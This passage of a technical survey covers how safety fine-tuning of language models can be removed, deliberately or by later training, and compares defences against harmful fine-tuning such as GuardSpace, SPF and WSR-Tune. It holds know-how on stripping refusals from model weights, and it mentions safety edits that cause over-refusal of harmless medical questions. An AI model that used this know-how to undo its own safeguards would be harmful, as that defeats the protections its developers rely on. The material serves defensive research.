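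## Undoing a safety edit, deliberately or by later training

A developer may want to remove a safety edit after finding that it makes the model refuse harmless medical questions. A customer can also erase a good edit by accident when fine-tuning the model for another task. Constraints on the safety training mainly make deliberate removal easier. Preventing accidental loss usually takes a separate constraint on the later training.

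### What a developer must keep

One feed-forward matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or 58.7 million numbers. The table shows what a developer would have to store to remove an edit from that matrix.

| Constraint on the edit | What to store | Numbers stored | How to remove the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | A and B | 18,432 | Subtract (α/r)BA |
| OFT, blocks of 32 | The adjustable entries of Q | 63,488 | Multiply by Rᵀ |
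| 90 percent of the weights frozen | Old values of the other 10 percent, and their positions | 5.9 million, plus positions | Write the old values back |
| Gradient projection, or no constraint | The full difference | 58.7 million | Subtract the difference |

LoRA is the simplest case because (α/r)BA is exactly the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, as *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) notes. Rank-one adapters on all 96 feed-forward matrices of this model would take up 3.5 megabytes at two bytes per number, compared with 16 gigabytes for a copy of the whole model.

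Multiplying by Rᵀ reverses a rotation only if R is exactly orthogonal, and in OFTv2 R is only approximately orthogonal. If R shrinks every vector by 6 percent, multiplying by the transpose shrinks it by another 6 percent, which leaves the weights about 12 percent too small. Using the true inverse of R avoids this, and inverting small blocks takes little compute.

Gradient projection saves no storage, because removing two directions from a gradient with billions of entries still lets almost every weight change. A null-space update can take less storage. If it can act on only k input directions, its rank is at most k, and for this matrix it can be stored as 18,432k numbers. That is smaller than the full weight difference only if k is below about 3,200.

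A compact edit is mostly a convenience, since the 16 gigabytes of disk space needed to keep the old checkpoint cost very little. A developer can keep many versions, send an edit to someone who already has the model, or switch one off without loading another model. If the edits are additive, like the successive LoRA patches of Mou and colleagues, the developer can subtract any one of them directly. Rotations are harder to remove individually. If the weights are R₂R₁W, removing R₁ and keeping R₂ means undoing both and then applying R₂ again.

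An unmerged adapter is the easiest to remove, because the developer can stop loading it. But a separate adapter slows the model. *EpiLoRA* (2026) measured the delay with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. For Qwen3-8B answering one request at a time, a rank-64 adapter added 16 percent to the response time with 16-bit weights and 43 percent with 4-bit weights. According to Hugging Face's documentation, merging removes this delay.

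### Rounding after a merge

Merging adds the update to the original weights and rounds the result to the format of the released model. *EpiLoRA* points out that, in a low-precision model, rounding leaves a weight unchanged unless its update exceeds half the gap between neighbouring values. In the common 16-bit format BF16, that gap is roughly 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the weight's size, so an update smaller than about 0.2 percent of its weight is lost to rounding. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reports that smaller updates lose a larger share of their size to rounding.

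The loss from merging can change what a model does. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared merged and unmerged versions of 51 checkpoints trained not to follow certain cues in their prompts. Before seeing any results, the researchers decided to accept a merged version only if it gave the same answer as the unmerged one on at least 99 percent of 3,406 test prompts and its three main rates changed by no more than two percentage points. Only three passed. Most rates changed little, but one training method, whose updates were small and spread out, became noticeably less effective after merging.

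Rounding is less of a problem when removing an edit. Suppose a format stores only multiples of 0.01 and a weight starts at 0.50. An update of 0.003 leaves it at 0.50, and an update of 0.007 moves it to 0.51. Subtracting the same updates gives 0.497 and 0.503, which both round back to 0.50. Each weight returns to its old value as long as the spacing between stored values is constant and the developer subtracts at high precision before rounding.

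In real formats, the spacing between values grows with the size of the number. If the example format stored only multiples of 0.02 above 1, an update of 0.022 would take a weight from 0.99 to 1.012, which rounds to 1.02. Subtracting 0.022 from 1.02 gives 0.998, which rounds to 1.00 instead of the original 0.99. This should affect few weights in BF16 and more in 4-bit formats, where the spacing changes every few values. Restoring the weights from a stored checkpoint avoids this error.

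### When later training has adapted to the edit

Subtraction is much less reliable after further training. Suppose two weights in successive layers both start at 1, and the model's output is their product. A safety edit raises the first weight to 2. A customer then trains the second weight to 1.5, so that the output is 3. Subtracting the edit exactly returns the first weight to 1, but the output becomes 1.5 rather than the original 1 or the 3 the customer wanted.

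If a safety edit makes a model too cautious for a customer's task, later training may make it refuse less by changing other parts of the network. Removing the edit would leave those changes in place, so the model could end up less cautious than it was before the edit. Restoring the edited weights to their old values would also erase any changes that later training made to them.

No published experiment appears to measure how well subtraction works after further training. The nearest evidence is from Resta, a 2024 method that instead adds a stored safety vector to a model after a customer has fine-tuned it. Kim and colleagues tested it on models trained for mathematics. On Llama 2 7B, it lowered the success rate of attacks from 20.8 to 10.6 percent and mathematics accuracy from 41.2 to 36.9 percent. On the 13-billion-parameter version, attack success did not fall. On Gemma 2 9B, accuracy fell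 by 12 points and attack success by less than one. A stored difference can apparently have quite different effects on a model that has been trained further.

The dependable remedy is to return to the checkpoint from before the edit and repeat the later training. This requires both the old weights and the customer's data, and it may cost far more than a compact edit saves on storage.

### Constraining the later training

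Later fine-tuning often weakens refusals even when the customer's data is harmless. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) corrects the customer's adapter after training, using only the difference between the aligned model's weights and the base model's. In each layer, it multiplies the adapter's update by a matrix built from that difference. If the result points in a sufficiently different direction from the original update, it replaces the original. A good balance between safety and usefulness required replacing about 11 percent of layers in Llama 2 7B and up to 35 percent in Llama 3 8B.

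Safe LoRA normally uses the matrix VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This matrix is quick to compute, but it is not a true projection. It multiplies the update's component along each singular direction of V by σ²/‖V‖, which is at most σ, the matching singular value. If V's singular values are small, Safe LoRA mostly shrinks the update in the layers it selects, so part of its safety benefit may come from undoing the customer's training.

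*Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) presents AlignGuard-LoRA, which instead uses penalties during training. It splits the update into a part along the most sensitive directions of the Fisher information matrix and a remainder, and penalizes the sensitive part more heavily. If one direction has a sensitivity of 9 and another a sensitivity of 1, the penalty for changes of Δ₁ and Δ₂ is 9Δ₁² + Δ₂². A further penalty discourages the two parts from changing the same weights. Das and colleagues report up to 50 percent less loss of alignment than with ordinary fine-tuning. However, they define the Fisher matrix using the loss on the customer's task, so the sensitive directions may be ones that matter for that task. They did check that movement along these directions reduced refusals.

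### GuardSpace

GuardSpace, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, reverses the roles in NSPO. NSPO keeps a model's outputs on ordinary text fixed during safety training, while GuardSpace keeps its outputs on harmful prompts fixed during a customer's training. The method has four steps:

- It runs harmful prompts through the aligned model, records the inputs X to each weight matrix W, and computes C = XXᵀ.
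- It takes the singular value decomposition of WC. The components with large singular values matter most for the response to harmful prompts, and GuardSpace freezes them. The 128 smallest components, with C divided back out, become the starting values of the adapter matrices B and A.
- It builds a projection P from the eigenvectors of C with eigenvalue zero, so that PX = 0. The frozen weights become W − BAP, which cancels the adapter's initial effect.
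- It trains B and A on the customer's data, always multiplying their product by P.

For example, if harmful prompts always produce the input (1, 2), the unused direction is (2, −1), and P is [0.8, −0.4; −0.4, 0.2]. Suppose the customer's training would change the weights by [0.5, 0; 0, 0]. The projected change is [0.4, −0.2; 0, 0], which adds nothing to the output for (1, 2). For an ordinary input of (1, 0), it adds 0.4, compared with 0.5 without the projection. The other 0.1 is lost because the ordinary input overlaps with the harmful one.

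The next table gives results for Llama 2 7B. The first two columns are averages over four tasks in which 10 percent of the training examples were harmful. The last two are for a mathematics task, first with no harmful examples and then with 20 percent. AsFT, from Yang and colleagues, penalizes movement away from the alignment direction.

| Method | Harmful answers, four tasks (%) | Task score, four tasks | Harmful answers, clean mathematics (%) | Harmful answers, 20 percent harmful data (%) |
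|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.4 | 34.6 | | |
| LoRA | 43.1 | 62.7 | 8.8 | 60.0 |
| Safe LoRA | 17.8 | 60.4 | 8.8 | 40.8 |
| AsFT | 8.1 | 62.8 | 2.4 | 20.8 |
| GuardSpace | 2.7 | 64.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

AsFT did slightly better than GuardSpace on clean data. GuardSpace's advantage appeared as the share of harmful examples grew, because its results stayed almost the same while those of the other methods got worse. In Lee and colleagues' tests, freezing whole layers failed to preserve most refusals at 15 percent harmful data, although those tests used different models and measures. The GuardSpace tests stop at 20 percent, so they do not cover a customer who trains only on harmful answers.

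Nearly all of the protection against harmful answers comes from the projection. Removing it raised the share of harmful answers after mathematics training with 10 percent harmful data from 3.6 to 52.0 percent, about as high as with plain LoRA. Removing only the special starting values raised the share to just 5.2 percent and lowered mathematics accuracy from 28.0 to 26.2 percent.

On four other models, GuardSpace cut the average share of harmful answers after mathematics training from 53.5 percent with LoRA to 7.6 percent, close to the 6.7 percent before training. However, Gemma 2 9B's mathematics accuracy fell from 77.2 to 70.2 percent. Mixing safety examples into the training data made that model equally safe and kept its accuracy at 76.2 percent.

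As with NSPO, the guarantee is probably only approximate in practice, because hundreds of prompts can easily use every input direction at least slightly. With too few prompts, however, the projection leaves open directions that other harmful requests use. The share of harmful answers was 24.8 percent with 120 prompts and 4.4 percent with 220, and adding more made little difference. Results varied little across three public collections of prompts and a mixture of them.

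Ponkshe and colleagues argue that defences based on safety subspaces are fundamentally limited because safety and usefulness share directions. GuardSpace avoids part of this objection because it needs only some input directions that harmful prompts hardly use, rather than directions that serve safety alone.

GuardSpace also makes the customer's own edit harder to remove. Dropping an ordinary LoRA adapter restores the original weight matrix W, but dropping a GuardSpace adapter leaves W − BAP, where B and A have their initial values. To recover W, the developer has to keep either those initial values or a copy of W.

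### Safety-preserving fine-tuning

GuardSpace fixes its projection before training starts. A different team, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), works on the gradients during training instead. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* presents their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), which rests on three findings. Safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, while the gradients of customers' tasks spread over many more dimensions. These two kinds of gradient often point in conflicting directions. A single safety example is enough to estimate the main safety direction.

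SPF therefore estimates the safety subspace from very little data, compares the task gradient with it, and removes the components that conflict. The calculation for one direction is the same as in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. If s is the safety gradient and g the task gradient, and their inner product g·s is negative, the corrected gradient is

g′ = g − (g·s/‖s‖²)s.

For s = (2, 0) and g = (−1, 3), g′ is (0, 3). To a first approximation, the corrected step leaves the safety loss unchanged and lowers the task loss 90 percent as much as the uncorrected step would.

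When the task has many dimensions and safety only a few, removing the conflict should only slightly reduce performance on the customer's task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues prove that training on the task still converges and that the loss of safety is bounded. They report that SPF recovers nearly all of the original safety, even when the customer's data is adversarial, and withstands long training and jailbreaks that adapt to the model. As with other gradient methods, curvature can still move training towards the protected directions if the subspace goes out of date.

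*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, tests how little data it takes to repair a model after fine-tuning has damaged its safety. The repair consists of ten passes over a single example, selected by a search over 256 candidates, that pairs a request to bypass security checks with a short refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and after the repair.

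| Model | Before | After harmful training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

In separate runs on ordinary tasks, the repair lowered performance by at most 0.3 points. It also worked on GPT-4.1, a closed model, though OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least ten examples.

These results suggest that harmful fine-tuning suppresses refusals without erasing what the model needs to produce them. All three models ended up refusing slightly more than they did originally, so the repair may have made them more cautious in general. The study's tests of usefulness cover broad knowledge and conversation but not harmless requests that sound dangerous. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues also repair models after fine-tuning, and their method also relies on safety information having low rank.

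### Weight-space reparameterization

Kim and colleagues' method, WSR-Tune, rewrites each weight matrix in coordinates based on refusals, then freezes the 10 percent of the resulting entries with the largest gradients on safety examples.

Kim and colleagues compared WSR-Tune with older methods on models that they fine-tuned for mathematics, without adding harmful examples. WSR-LoRA is the adapter version of WSR-Tune. SN-Tune freezes neurons that seem important for safety, and SaLoRA projects adapter updates away from the inputs that harmful prompts produce. Attack success in the table is an average over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The mathematics test for Llama 3.1 is harder than the one for Llama 2.

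| Method | Llama 2 7B, attack success (%) | Llama 2 7B, mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B, attack success (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 20.8 | 41.2 | 9.3 | 12.1 |
| SN-Tune | 27.2 | 39.0 | 54.4 | 13.6 |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9 | 39.0 | 5.6 | 13.7 |
| LoRA | 25.9 | 36.2 | 5.8 | 25.3 |
| AsFT | 5.3 | 19.7 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 8.3 | 31.1 | 3.9 | 22.0 |
| SaLoRA | 30.8 | 38.7 | 6.6 | 23.2 |
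| WSR-LoRA | 7.4 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 24.0 |

Several older methods did poorly here. SN-Tune made both models easier to attack than ordinary training did, which is more evidence that freezing a small set of neurons leaves other ways to weaken safety. AsFT kept the models safe mainly by preventing them from learning mathematics. Safe LoRA lost less accuracy, and SaLoRA did not protect either model.

Among the methods that train the full weights, WSR-Tune gave the best combination of safety and mathematics performance. But on Llama 3.1, plain LoRA was almost equally safe and scored nearly twice as high on mathematics. Full-weight training seems to have gone badly on that model, so improving on it is only weak evidence for WSR-Tune. A developer choosing a method for Llama 3.1 would do better to start with LoRA. Compared with plain LoRA, WSR-LoRA lowers attack success by 1.6 points and the mathematics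 score by 1.3 points.

The change of coordinates also contributes less than the main comparison suggests. On Llama 2 7B, choosing the weights the same way but freezing them in the original coordinates lowered attack success to 9.2 percent and kept mathematics accuracy at 40.4. Changing coordinates lowered attack success by another 2.3 points and mathematics accuracy by 1.4.

The share of numbers frozen made little difference to attack success, which was 6.8 percent with 1 percent frozen, 6.9 percent with 10 percent frozen and 5.1 percent with 50 percent frozen. If freezing 1 percent works about as well as freezing 50 percent, the new coordinates may help in some way other than freezing. Kim and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales each coordinate separately, so changing the coordinates alters training even with nothing frozen. The smallest share they tested was 1 percent, so their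 tests do not separate this effect from the effect of freezing.

The separation between safety and the customer's task is also incomplete, though it is better in the new coordinates than in the original ones. On new examples, the directions frozen in the new coordinates carried 53 percent of the activity from safety prompts and 36 percent of the activity from mathematics. With the same share frozen in the original coordinates, the figures were 32 and 29 percent.

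AsFT's results show how much these rankings depend on the set-up. In the GuardSpace tests, its mathematics accuracy was slightly higher than LoRA's (26.0 against 23.8 percent), but in Kim and colleagues' tests it cut accuracy almost in half. Kim and colleagues cite GuardSpace and SPF but do not test them, so there is no direct comparison of the three newer methods. GuardSpace and WSR-Tune were also tested against different threats. GuardSpace's main tests mixed harmful examples into the training data, while WSR-Tune's used harmless data followed by jailbreaks.

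### Who else can separate the edit

If a safety edit is compact and its developer can separate it from the rest of the model, anyone else who holds the weights may be able to do the same. How much this matters depends on who has access. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep its safety edits in separate files at little risk, because its users never handle the weights. If it also offers fine-tuning, it controls the training process and can apply GuardSpace, SPF or WSR-Tune to every customer's job. *Safety at One Shot* is about this setting. Someone who downloads a model also controls the training and can leave these constraints out, so they can't stop a determined user from undoing the edit, though they can protect a careful user from doing so by accident.

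For downloadable models, a compact edit may add less risk than it seems to. Developers often publish the base model as well, which makes Safe LoRA practical but also means that a version without the safety training is already available. Training on small amounts of harmful data also removed most refusals in the models Lee and colleagues tested, even though their safety training had been free to change every weight. No published study appears to compare how well low-rank and full-rank safety edits resist removal when both produce the same refusals, so it is unclear how much limiting the rank makes an edit easier to remove.

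Making a safety edit hard to remove still conflicts with keeping it separate from other abilities. An edit is hard to remove if removing it also damages abilities the user wants, which requires safety and those abilities to depend on the same weights. Projection and null-space methods try to reduce that dependence. The more they succeed, the less removing the edit would damage those abilities.

SGTM avoids this conflict because it deletes dangerous knowledge instead of adding refusals. An outsider therefore has no safety edit to remove and would have to teach the model the missing knowledge.
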